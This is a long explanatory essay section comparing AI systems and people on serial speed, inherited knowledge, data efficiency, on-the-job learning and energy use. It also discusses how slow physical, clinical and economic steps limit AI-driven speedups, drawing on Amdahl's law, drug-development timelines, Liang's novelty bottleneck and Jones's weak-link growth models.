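A typist produces about one token a second, so the second column also shows how many times faster than a typist each system writes. Speeds vary widely among the AI systems, and the two fastest are unusual. GPT-OSS-120B has only about an eighth as many weights as Kimi K2.6. Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which drafts many tokens at once and then refines them, so it does not need a separate pass for each token.

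DeepSeek's speed of 78 tokens a second is well below the 200 calculated in the worked example for the same number of active weights. The gap need not reflect weaker hardware. Ali and colleagues point out that the speed of a service running on ordinary AI chips depends partly on the operator, who can always speed it up by making the batches smaller and charging more. They also warn that the published figures come from different test conditions and do not form a fair ranking.

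GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, an instance writing without a break would produce 360,000 tokens in an hour for $18, plus the charge for input. That is within the range of human hourly wages, but few people could type that much in less than 100 hours.

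Models read text much faster than they write it. All the tokens of a document exist from the start, so the chip can process many of them each time it loads the weights, and its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than memory. At 10,000 tokens a second, roughly what one A100 could manage with the 7-billion-weight model, reading a 100,000-word book takes 13 seconds, compared with about seven hours for a person.

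### Why tokens are a poor unit of thought

People think faster than they type. A mathematician may stare at a problem for an hour and then write one line, so counting her tokens would miss most of her work. A reasoning model often writes thousands of tokens that the user never sees before it gives a short answer. If this hidden reasoning corresponds to the mathematician's silent hour, comparing the model's output speed with her typing speed greatly exaggerates the difference in how fast they think.

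Models also differ in how many tokens they use for a task. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in its index of coding tasks. Suppose one model writes 200 tokens a second and uses 20,000 tokens for a task, while another writes 80 a second and uses 4,000. The first finishes in 100 seconds and the second in 50. A smaller model can also write faster by doing less computing per token, while making more mistakes.

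Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* defines output speed as the tokens per second received after the first chunk arrives, so it excludes the wait before that chunk. Output speed is a reasonable way to compare two services that run the same model, but comparing a model with a person requires timing both on whole tasks.

### Five thousand years of chess in nine hours

A fast system can also gain experience in less time. The best-known case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its neural network started from random weights and had no human games to study (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). For each move, the program simulated 800 continuations, guided by the network's estimates of which moves were promising and who was winning. After each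 game, training adjusted the weights so that the network would better predict the result and the moves favored by the simulations. The improved network then played the next games.

| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Time to overtake an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 12 hours | 24 million | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
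| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

After training, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, at a minute a move, and lost none.

If people played 44 million games one after another, at an hour each, they would take about 5,000 years. AlphaZero played that many in nine hours, almost five million times faster. Only part of this difference came from serial speed. Silver and colleagues generated the games on 5,000 of Google's AI chips, using 45,000 hours of chip time in total. Each chip completed a game every 3.7 seconds on average, about a thousand times faster than the hour-long game, and the other factor of 5,000 came from running the chips in parallel.

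The games could run in parallel because they didn't depend on one another, but each update to the network had to follow the one before it. Training took 700,000 steps, averaging about 46 milliseconds each. More chips would have produced more games per step but would not necessarily have made the steps faster.

AlphaZero's match with Stockfish also illustrates why raw speed is a poor measure of thought. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, but AlphaZero played better because its network was far more selective about which positions to examine.

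AlphaZero's method depended on a fast, exact simulator. The program had the exact rules of the game and used them to work out the position after each move, recognize the end of a game and score the result. A computer does all of this in a tiny fraction of a second, without error. A simulated game of chess follows the same rules as a real one, so what the program learned in simulation also held against real opponents.

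Few other activities have a simulator like that. A program that learned medicine from simulated drug trials would also learn the simulation's mistakes, and correcting them would take real trials lasting months or years. Programming and mathematics are closer to chess because a computer can quickly run a test or check a formal proof, although a program can pass its tests and still not do what its users want. Genewein and colleagues suggest that future AI systems could simulate or replay many lifetimes of experience to train a specialist, then copy it as many times as needed. How well this would work depends on the quality of the simulation in each field.

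AlphaZero started with almost no prior knowledge. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so the shogi network gained nothing from the 44 million games of chess. AlphaZero's speed was enough to make up for starting from scratch, at least where experience was so easy to generate.

### Subjective time

Writers who imagine much faster minds often describe the difference in terms of subjective time. In Sotala's example, a mind with twice the serial power of a human brain might experience two seconds for every second that passes for people. Even a mind that runs only 10% faster gains more than a month over a year, and Sotala expected it to outcompete an otherwise equal mind.

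He also described a "speed explosion", in which fast digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation sooner. If the first generation takes two years and each one doubles the researchers' speed, the design times are 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, so any number of generations would take less than four years in total. That limit no longer holds if any step, such as building a factory, does not speed up along with the researchers.

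The writer Holden Karnofsky considered larger speedups in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. His digital people are much like Sotala's uploads, and he thought they might run thousands or even millions of times faster than the originals. They could also run slowly to save money. A temporary copy could work on a problem at high speed and then retire to a slow, cheap life. A manager with several teams could speed up whichever one was behind so that all parts of a project were ready at the same time.

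In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky wrote that neuroscientists know too little about the brain to simulate anyone, though he would bet that it will eventually be possible. He believed such simulations would be conscious, but his economic argument did not depend on this, because copies without any experience could be just as productive. In that argument, subjective time measures only how much thinking gets done per hour of clock time.

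This measure has a clear meaning for an upload. If a computer simulates one second of a particular brain's activity in a hundredth of a second, the upload runs at a hundred times human speed. A language model has no original brain to compare its speed with. At 200 tokens a second it writes about 40 times faster than a person reads, but that does not mean it experiences 40 seconds in every second or gets 40 times as much thinking done. It also does nothing between requests. Forecasts that assign AI workers a multiple of human thinking speed, such as the scenario AI 2027, need another basis for the number.

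A very fast mind would find the rest of the world slow. Genewein and colleagues describe a speculation by Marcus Hutter, a co-author, about digital minds that live in a virtual world and keep moving to faster computers. These minds might notice no change in themselves, only that the physical world was slowing down. At a thousand times human speed, an eight-hour laboratory test would seem to take eleven months. At a million times, a human colleague's five-second sentence would seem to last 58 days.

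## The case that human learning has advantages of its own

Hinton's argument makes human learning look like a poor substitute for copying a file. His critics can reply that people inherit more than he allows and need far less data than AI systems do to learn a language. People also keep learning at work, which today's AI systems mostly do not.

### What genes pass on

Many animals can do things that nobody taught them. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Deer mice dig burrows in the style of their own species even when foster parents of another species raise them. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argues from such cases that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. Human babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and he thinks inborn circuits may give them a similar head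 start on language. So although Bostrom's newborn remembers nothing its parents learned, it still inherits some abilities.

However, the genome cannot contain a plan of the whole brain. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or 100 trillion connections in total. Identifying the neuron at the other end of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* uses a more conservative estimate of one bit per connection, and the list is still about 17,000 times too long.

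The tiny worm *C. elegans* has a genome large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. It has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has only about 91,000 entries, while its genome holds about 200 million bits.

Zador calls the mismatch in larger animals the genomic bottleneck. Because the genome is too small for a wiring plan, it has to contain rules for wiring instead. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. Zador suggests the bottleneck may be useful. Transfer learning usually passes on all or most of a network's connections, including those specific to the old task, while a genome has room only for general rules, which are more likely to work on other tasks.

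Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea on artificial networks. They trained one network to recognize handwritten digits and a second, much smaller one to act as its genome. The small network received the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. With 1,973 parameters, it could generate a network of 636,010 parameters that read 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network.

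The most favourable result for Zador's suggestion came from a simulated cheetah rewarded for running forward. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as sliding along on its chin, but the cheetah ran normally when controlled by networks that had passed through the bottleneck. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by 50%, these networks adapted much faster than exact copies of the fully trained ones, which first had to unlearn the odd solutions. Losing information in transmission was an advantage here, but it didn't help in another test, where a network generated from the digit genome learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights.

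These experiments overstate what biology can do in one respect. After each round of training, the researchers updated the genome to match what the network had learned, which they acknowledge evolution cannot do. A mother who learns to read does not pass on the skill through her genes. Genomes change only by mutation and recombination, and selection keeps the changes that happen to help, over many generations. Genetic inheritance is real but slow, and it leaves out what individuals learn during their lives, which is what Bostrom said was missing.

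### What culture passes on

Culture can pass on what parents learned. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares it to a ratchet. People copy a technique faithfully enough to keep it, somebody improves it, and the next generation starts from the improved version. This process, called cumulative culture, lets a society build up knowledge that no individual could have worked out.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan cooks in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root crop that contains enough cyanide to poison people slowly. They scrape, grate and wash the root, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, but the remaining poison may take years to do visible damage, so a cook who tried shortcuts would be unlikely to notice the mistake. Tukanoan cooks are safe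 because they copy their elders, whether or not anyone can explain the steps.

The same example shows how culture loses information. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian procedure, and Henrich notes that chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem there. Skills also disappear when the last person who has them dies without an apprentice, though writing reduces such losses.

Language models also inherit the written part of accumulated culture through their training text, including Henrich's account of manioc. They miss whatever nobody wrote down, such as how the grated root should feel when it is ready, which an apprentice can learn by standing next to the cook. Culture therefore weakens the claim that people learn from scratch, but it does little to show that people inherit more than machines do.

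### A hundred million words

Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading without sleep at 240 words a minute would need about 89,000 years to finish. A child learns to speak fluently from perhaps 100 million words or fewer, about a hundred thousand times fewer than Llama 3.

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition started in 2023, researchers try to close this gap by training language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest complete results. One test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on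 BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. So a network can learn a great deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, without anyone building grammar into it.

The small models did not learn other abilities as well from so little text. They fell short of people on GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also did far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. And the organizers found that the models could not reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for this formed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is more than any BabyLM entrant may use, even counting repeated passes over the same text.

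Progress has been uneven. In the 100-million-word track, the best new entry scored 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 scored by one version of the previous year's winner retrained under the new rules. Entries did better in the 10-million-word track, where two averaged 42.3 across all tasks, compared with 37.4 for the best baseline.

Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a fourth round with a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. The final results are not yet out, as ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop* is due to take place in Budapest on 28 October 2026. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes two entries that stood sixth and seventh of 55 on an early leaderboard for the 100-million-word track. One of them had the track's highest score on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world. It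 scored 59.5, where guessing would earn 50.

The comparison with children is rough in both directions. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, note that a model may go through its text ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), the larger track now limits total exposure to a billion words. Much of the text is also unlike anything a toddler hears. Bazin and colleagues calculate that speech to children made up only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text. A third of that text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model, so some of the winner's knowledge was distilled from a model trained on far more text than a child hears.

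A child sees and touches the things people are talking about, and can ask questions. So far, adding pictures or conversation hasn't helped the models catch up. The only new entry in the 2025 picture track scored below the baselines, although the organizers think the design of the track may partly explain the low score. Feedback from a larger teacher model produced some good entries, but was less effective overall than plain training on text.

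Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally remain below human level, even on syntax, and that making the text more childlike has mixed effects. They take this as a sign that children and language models compute differently. So humans do have an advantage in data efficiency, at least for learning a first language.

### Whether evolution counts as training

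The usual reply is that evolution gave the child a head start of several hundred million years. Zador himself suggests that training an artificial network corresponds to evolution and learning combined. Evolution is an outer loop that runs over generations and shapes the brain each animal is born with, while learning is an inner loop that runs within one life. Training a network from random weights has to cover both, so comparing its data with a child's leaves out most of what produced the child's abilities.

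Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate that life on Earth has performed between 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵² elementary chemical operations, and that large language models train on 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits. (Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, at about four characters each, come to 5 × 10¹⁴ bits.) These numbers cannot be compared directly, because the first counts chemical events and the second counts data. Nearly all of the chemistry was cells digesting food and repairing themselves, and much of it, such as bacteria breaking down sugar two billion years ago, added nothing to human knowledge of language.

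The genomic bottleneck limits how much evolution could have passed on to human learners. All of it has to fit into 750 megabytes, along with instructions for building the liver and the skeleton. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up about 2,000 times as much space. The genome can't contain English vocabulary, because a baby adopted from Korea learns English as easily as one born in London. It can only supply a brain structure and ways of learning that suit any human language. Engineers do the equivalent work for AI systems when they choose an architecture and a training method, and their experience isn't counted as training data either.

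Networks that start from a compressed genome should learn faster if good wiring rules explain why children learn so quickly. Shuvaev and colleagues expected faster learning, but were surprised when, in a test with photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level and then improved along the same curve as networks that started from random weights. They did find faster learning in a few other cases, such as the cheetah in stronger gravity. For the most part, though, their experiment did not reproduce whatever makes children learn so efficiently.

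So a child is not an untrained network, although evolution should not be treated as equivalent to reading trillions of words. The unexplained efficiency of children matters to someone who wants to understand intelligence. For an employer, childhood and pre-training are both already complete, so the useful comparison is between an adult and a finished model, each facing a new task. The model can often pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt, but it has more trouble retaining what it has learned.

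### Why a deployed model stops learning

An apprentice electrician who gets a shock from a badly labelled fuse box will check the labels the next day and for years afterwards. A deployed language model that is corrected after a similar mistake will usually repeat it in the next conversation, because its weights have not changed.

The main objection to Hinton's picture of copies that instantly share what they learn comes from an opinion piece in the Korean outlet OhmyNews. It warns that the public will take his words to mean that copies around the world are learning from their users right now. It argues that chatbots reinforce that impression because the software stores earlier conversations and adds them to the next request.

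The warning is fair, but the piece goes too far in suggesting that shared learning could hardly work because data from one server might raise a weight that data from another would lower. Averaging routinely resolves such conflicts during training, but it is difficult to do safely and usefully after release.

The best-known disadvantage of neural networks compared with human learners is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new loses what it learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, when they taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then taught it to add two. The network lost its ability to add one as it learned to add two.

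A network with two weights can show how learning one task erases another. Suppose it can do task A whenever its weights add up to 1, and training has left both at 0.5. Task B needs the first weight to be 1. Training on B alone raises the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 0.5, so the sum is now 1.5 and the network can no longer do task A. The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 1 and 0 would have worked, but nothing in the data for B pushed the second weight to 0. Training on a mixture of A and B, instead of one after the other, would have found that solution.

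Mixing old examples with the new ones is therefore the simplest remedy, and many neuroscientists think the brain does something similar when it replays recent experiences during sleep. Another remedy is to limit changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. A third is to freeze the original network and train a small add-on. All three have drawbacks. Replaying old examples requires the old data and extra computing, and protecting old weights leaves the network less able to learn new tasks.

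Developers would have reasons to keep the weights fixed even if forgetting were solved. Some users joke, make mistakes or try to mislead the model, and OhmyNews notes that filtering their conversations would take a lot of work. A model that changes every day would also differ from the version that passed its safety tests. Giving each user separate weights would lose much of the efficiency of batching, which depends on all the conversations using the same weights.

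### Notes, memory files and changed weights

In 2026, most of what people call on-the-job learning in AI systems involves text. The alternatives differ in what they change and how long the change lasts.

| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | How other copies get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text the model reads before answering | Until the session ends | Someone sends them the text |
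| Notes and memory files | Stored text that software adds to later requests | Until someone deletes it | They open the same file |
| Fine-tuning after release | The weights, or a small add-on to them | Until later training overwrites it | They load the new weights |
| A new version | The weights | Until later training overwrites it | Users switch to the new version |

Text is a better way to keep and share lessons than it may sound. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, as much as someone could say in two working weeks of non-stop talking. A coding agent that keeps a file of lessons about a company's software can avoid repeating its mistakes, and a thousand copies can read that file as soon as one of them has written it. This is perhaps the closest thing in everyday use to Hinton's example of 10,000 people who all know what one of them has learned.

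But it relies on words, the narrow channel that he considers the human handicap. Notes are good for facts and instructions, such as the location of a file or the name of a client. They are worse for skills that take practice, just as nobody learns the violin from a manual. The model also has to find the relevant note among thousands and process it again for each task, which slows the model down as the context grows.

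Updating a model's weights would be a deeper form of learning, and research on it has made progress. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and then tested how much general knowledge it kept. Its score on general questions dropped by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and by 71% when they trained a small add-on instead. When they updated only the few memory slots that the new facts activated most, it dropped by 11%. The model was small and the lessons were isolated facts, so the result doesn't show that a model could get better at a job over several years, as an employee can. But it suggests that how much a neural network forgets depends a good deal on the training method.

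### Retraining at intervals

A model's knowledge can be months out of date even if its developer replaces it often. This weakens one reply open to defenders of digital intelligence, that frequent replacement removes the need for a model to learn every day. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, about three months apart. A new version may not involve new pre-training, and its training data usually stops some months before its release. If the data stops six months before release and the next version arrives three months after, the model's newest knowledge is between six and nine months old while it is in use.

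An electrician who gets a shock has learned to check the labels by the next morning. Retraining a model is slower than that, but faster than teaching a whole profession. A thousand electricians may each have to get a shock, or at least sit through a training course, before they all check the labels, while a developer who gets the lesson into the next version teaches it to every copy at once. People therefore have the advantage where knowledge is local and changes quickly, such as the habits of a particular customer, and retraining has the advantage where the same lesson is useful to millions of users and will still be true next year.

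The developer also has to obtain a lesson before retraining a model on it. Much of what a worker learns on the job is private to the employer, and a correction made in one conversation may never reach the next training run. Retraining does let models learn from experience, but it does not give a particular copy a growing understanding of its workplace.

### Narrow channels and low power

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, starts from the same gap in bandwidth as Hinton but reaches a very different conclusion. He defines a mind's embodiment factor as the ratio of how much it can compute to how much it can communicate. People can communicate only a small fraction of what they think. Lawrence argues that an intelligence with this limitation is locked in, and must build rich models of the world and of other people so that it can communicate in a few words.

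The ratio of computation to communication can be estimated from other researchers' published figures. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, counting each firing of a neuron or synapse as one operation. At the measured speech rate of 39 bits a second, that is at least 25 trillion operations per bit spoken. An NVIDIA B200 that performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and sends data over a 100-gigabit link performs about 45,000 operations per bit sent. By this estimate, the human ratio is at least half a billion times higher.

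Lawrence's account fits everyday conversation. When a woman texts her husband "it's happened again", he may know at once that the boiler has broken down, because he has a detailed model of her and of their house. Two machines could exchange the boiler's records instead. The account explains why people need such models, but it doesn't show that their models are better than those a machine can learn. A language model also has to predict what people will say from the little they have said so far, so it is under some of the same pressure to model them. And if narrow channels do improve learning, engineers can build them into machines, as Shuvaev and colleagues did with their artificial genomes.

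The brain's low energy use is harder to dispute. It runs on about 20 watts, and Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the whole body uses around 100. Over 20 years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. A 90-day training run on 100,000 chips, each drawing one kilowatt, would use 216 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as 62,000 brains use in 20 years.

Copying also spreads the energy used to train a model across many workers. If the finished model did the work of a million people, its training would have taken less energy per worker than one brain uses in 16 months. Running the copies takes energy as well, but a server that draws 10 kilowatts and handles 500 conversations at once uses 20 watts for each, the same as a brain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year, while the brain's energy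 use stays the same. Training one person still takes much less energy than training one model, which matters most for work that only a few people will ever need to do.

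## The case that slow steps outside the machine set the pace

Change may still be slow even if every claim about machines' speed and inherited knowledge is true, because most work includes steps that no computer performs, such as growing cells, pouring concrete or waiting for a committee to meet. Those steps take as long as before, however fast the thinking between them becomes.

Amdahl's law, in the form used earlier, gives the benefit of adding workers to a job. A more general form gives the benefit of speeding up part of one. If a share *f* of a process runs *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole process runs faster by a factor of

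1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and an AI system can do 80 of them 50 times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 1.6 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 21.6 hours, a speedup of about 4.6 times. Even a system with unlimited speed would leave the 20 hours, so the speedup can never exceed 5 times. If the system can do 95 of the hours 50 times faster, they shrink to 1.9. The project then takes 6.9 hours, a speedup of about 14.5 times, and the limit rises to 20 times.

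Once a system is fast, extending it to more steps helps far more than making it faster. Raising its speed on the original 80 hours of work from 50 to 1,000 times a person's would only increase the overall speedup from 4.6 to just under 5. Having it take over another 15 hours of work at 50 times a person's speed would triple the overall speedup. So the case for slow change depends mostly on how much of the work stays outside the machine.

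The law also assumes that the steps in a process stay the same. A fast thinker might plan so well that a laboratory needs three experiments instead of ten, which would shorten a part of the process that the calculation treats as fixed.

### Thirteen years to a new drug

Drug development is a good test because so much of it happens in laboratories and hospitals. In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues, most of them at the drug company Eli Lilly, published typical durations for the stages of drug development.

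| Stage | What happens | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Chemists find a promising compound and improve it | 4.5 |
| Preclinical testing | Researchers test its safety in cells and animals | 1 |
| Phase 1 trial | A few volunteers take it, mainly to check safety | 1.5 |
| Phase 2 trial | Patients take it, to see whether it works | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 trial | Many more patients take it, to confirm the result | 2.5 |
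| Approval and launch | Regulators review the evidence and sales begin | 1.5 |
| Total | | 13.5 |

Suppose AI makes all of discovery 50 times faster. This is generous, since chemists also have to make and test the compounds. Discovery then takes about 33 days, but the remaining stages still take nine years, so the whole process is only 1.5 times faster.

In 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later. Nearly all of that time went on steps after the design. But eleven months is far less than nine years, and the slow steps were much shorter partly because people had a strong reason to shorten them. Companies overlapped the trial phases and built production lines before they had results, and governments took on much of the financial risk. The virus was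 also spreading so quickly that the trials soon had enough infections to compare.

Better drugs would also need smaller trials, because the number of patients required falls with the square of the size of the drug's effect. A drug that helps twice as much needs only about a quarter as many patients. If smaller trials and faster recruitment halved the length of all three phases, and discovery took 33 days, developing a new drug would take 5.8 years, 2.3 times faster than now. But a trial that has to follow each patient for a year takes at least a year, however good the drug is.

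The share of drugs that succeed matters as well as the time each one takes. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI chose candidates well enough that three in ten succeeded, companies would get three times as many new drugs from the same number of trials, even if each drug took as long as before.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes an intermediate position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system smarter than most Nobel laureates and 10 to 100 times faster than people. He expects it to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. That tenfold speedup would be extraordinary, but it is modest for millions of geniuses who each think at least ten times faster than a person.

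Amodei argues that progress needs more than intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to run one after another. In some fields the data does not exist yet, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and habits also restrict what people will let an AI system do. Amodei thinks most of these limits weaken with time, because intelligent systems can design better experiments and invent new instruments. He also argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology, and that more talent could have produced some of them years earlier.

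Amodei's estimate is a judgment, not derived from a formula, but *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) shows that it fits Amdahl's law. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% consists of insights that each depend on the last, then speeding up the routine part can make science at most ten times faster, and only if that part takes no time at all. If the routine part runs 50 times faster, science as a whole runs about 8.5 times faster, and a century of progress takes about 12 years. Liang gives no measurement of the 90%, so the calculation explains how Amodei could be right but adds no evidence that he is.

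### The novelty bottleneck

Liang's main concern is how much human effort it takes to direct AI agents. Suppose that an agent is organizing a conference, and that the task consists of *E* small decisions. Many are routine, such as the size of the name badges. Others depend on what the organizer wants, such as whom to invite, and the agent cannot predict the answer. The model calls these decisions novel, and ν is their share of the total. The organizer has to specify what she wants in the novel cases, verify the agent's work, correct its mistakes and divide the task into pieces that the agent can handle. Her total effort is

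*H* = (ν + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*_d) × *E*,

where the three *c* terms are the average cost per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing up the work. A conference with twice as many decisions takes her twice as much effort. A better agent makes the numbers in the brackets smaller, but the effort stays proportional to the size of the task.

The result depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
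|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent of one another | One general instruction can settle many of them |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and a constant share is novel | The agent gets some novel decisions partly right |
| A person has to inspect the work in order to verify it | Automatic tests or formal proofs can do the checking |
| The person knows what she wants from the start | She has to stay involved in order to find out |
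| The agent does not learn during the task | Each answer makes later questions rarer |

Liang acknowledges that the first two assumptions already contain the conclusion, and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". If each decision takes a fixed amount of effort on average, total effort must grow in proportion to the number of decisions. The paper's simulations use the same assumptions, so they cannot confirm this independently, but they do show how much a better agent helps. When 30% of decisions are novel, the human effort per decision is 0.84 units with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with one that makes fewer mistakes and catches most of them itself.

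In Liang's model, human effort stays proportional to the size of the task until all four costs reach zero, then abruptly stops depending on it. Liang considers this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong, especially if agents start to learn on the job. If the chance that an agent has to ask a question is inversely proportional to the number of decisions it has already seen, it asks about 7.5 questions in the first 1,000 decisions and fewer than one in the next 1,000. An apprentice's questions taper off in a similar way over the first year. Deployed models mostly lack this kind of learning, though notes and memory files provide some of it.

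Human effort can also be very small even when it grows in proportion to the task. Someone who spends one minute directing each hour of an agent's work gets 60 hours of work from the agent for every hour of her own. Liang agrees that a tenfold cut in human effort would be enormous by historical standards.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 95% per step, the chance is 0.6%. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person would have to check after every 22 steps at the 99% rate and after every 4 at the 95% rate. These numbers apply to work where errors stay hidden, since an agent that can tell when it has made a mistake needs fewer checks.

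In Liang's model, new insights also build on earlier ones, so thinking faster produces them sooner, but running more copies in parallel does not. A system that thinks 100 times faster than a researcher could do a year of that thinking in under four days. On this view, speed is the advantage that matters at the frontier of knowledge, and copying mostly helps people use what they already know.

Liang asserts that insight is serial but does not demonstrate it. Much research is a search among ideas, most of which fail. If each idea has a 1% chance of working, a single researcher needs 100 attempts on average, while 100 copies that try different ideas have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds in the first round. Copies can therefore shorten the search for each insight, even if the insights have to come in order. The benefit shrinks if the copies produce the same ideas, as copies of one model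 tend to. When the next insight depends on an experiment, neither faster thinking nor more copies help until the result comes in.

Coordination also slows groups of people. Liang models a team in which everyone uses AI agents and has to fit their work together with everyone else's. In the numerical example, agents that make each person ten times more productive reduce the best team size from 100 people to 18, but the time to finish falls only from 100 units to 55. The time doesn't fall further because, in the model, larger outputs are harder to combine and people have to combine them. If agents could do the extra combining, the same formula would give a time of about 32 units.

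### Weak links in the economy

Economists make a similar argument about whole countries. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory is named after the rubber booster seal that stiffened in cold weather and caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. According to the theory, when a product needs many steps, failure at one of them can destroy the value of all the others. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such steps weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

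US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, while electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, suggests that the economy may have needed all of those inventions just to keep growing at that rate.

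Jones and Tonetti (2026) model weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The model's most important number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one steering wheel. At any σ below 1, including the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, every task is essential, and an unlimited supply of one still leaves total output finite.

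They then ask what would happen if machines could do certain tasks in unlimited amounts. If those tasks make up a share *c* of GDP, and the output of all other tasks stays the same, total output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *c*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table gives the gains for software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and for cognitive labour, which is assumed to be half of all labour and so a third of GDP.

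| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive labour (33% of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

A gain of 19% from unlimited thinking is surprisingly low. It depends heavily on σ and on the assumption that other tasks stay the same, which means that the accountants and programmers AI replaces produce nothing else. If they and their equipment could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) and the gain would be 78%. That is too optimistic, since few accountants can quickly become electricians. But some of the displaced workers would find other useful work, so 19% is probably too low as a long-run estimate, even if σ is 0.3.

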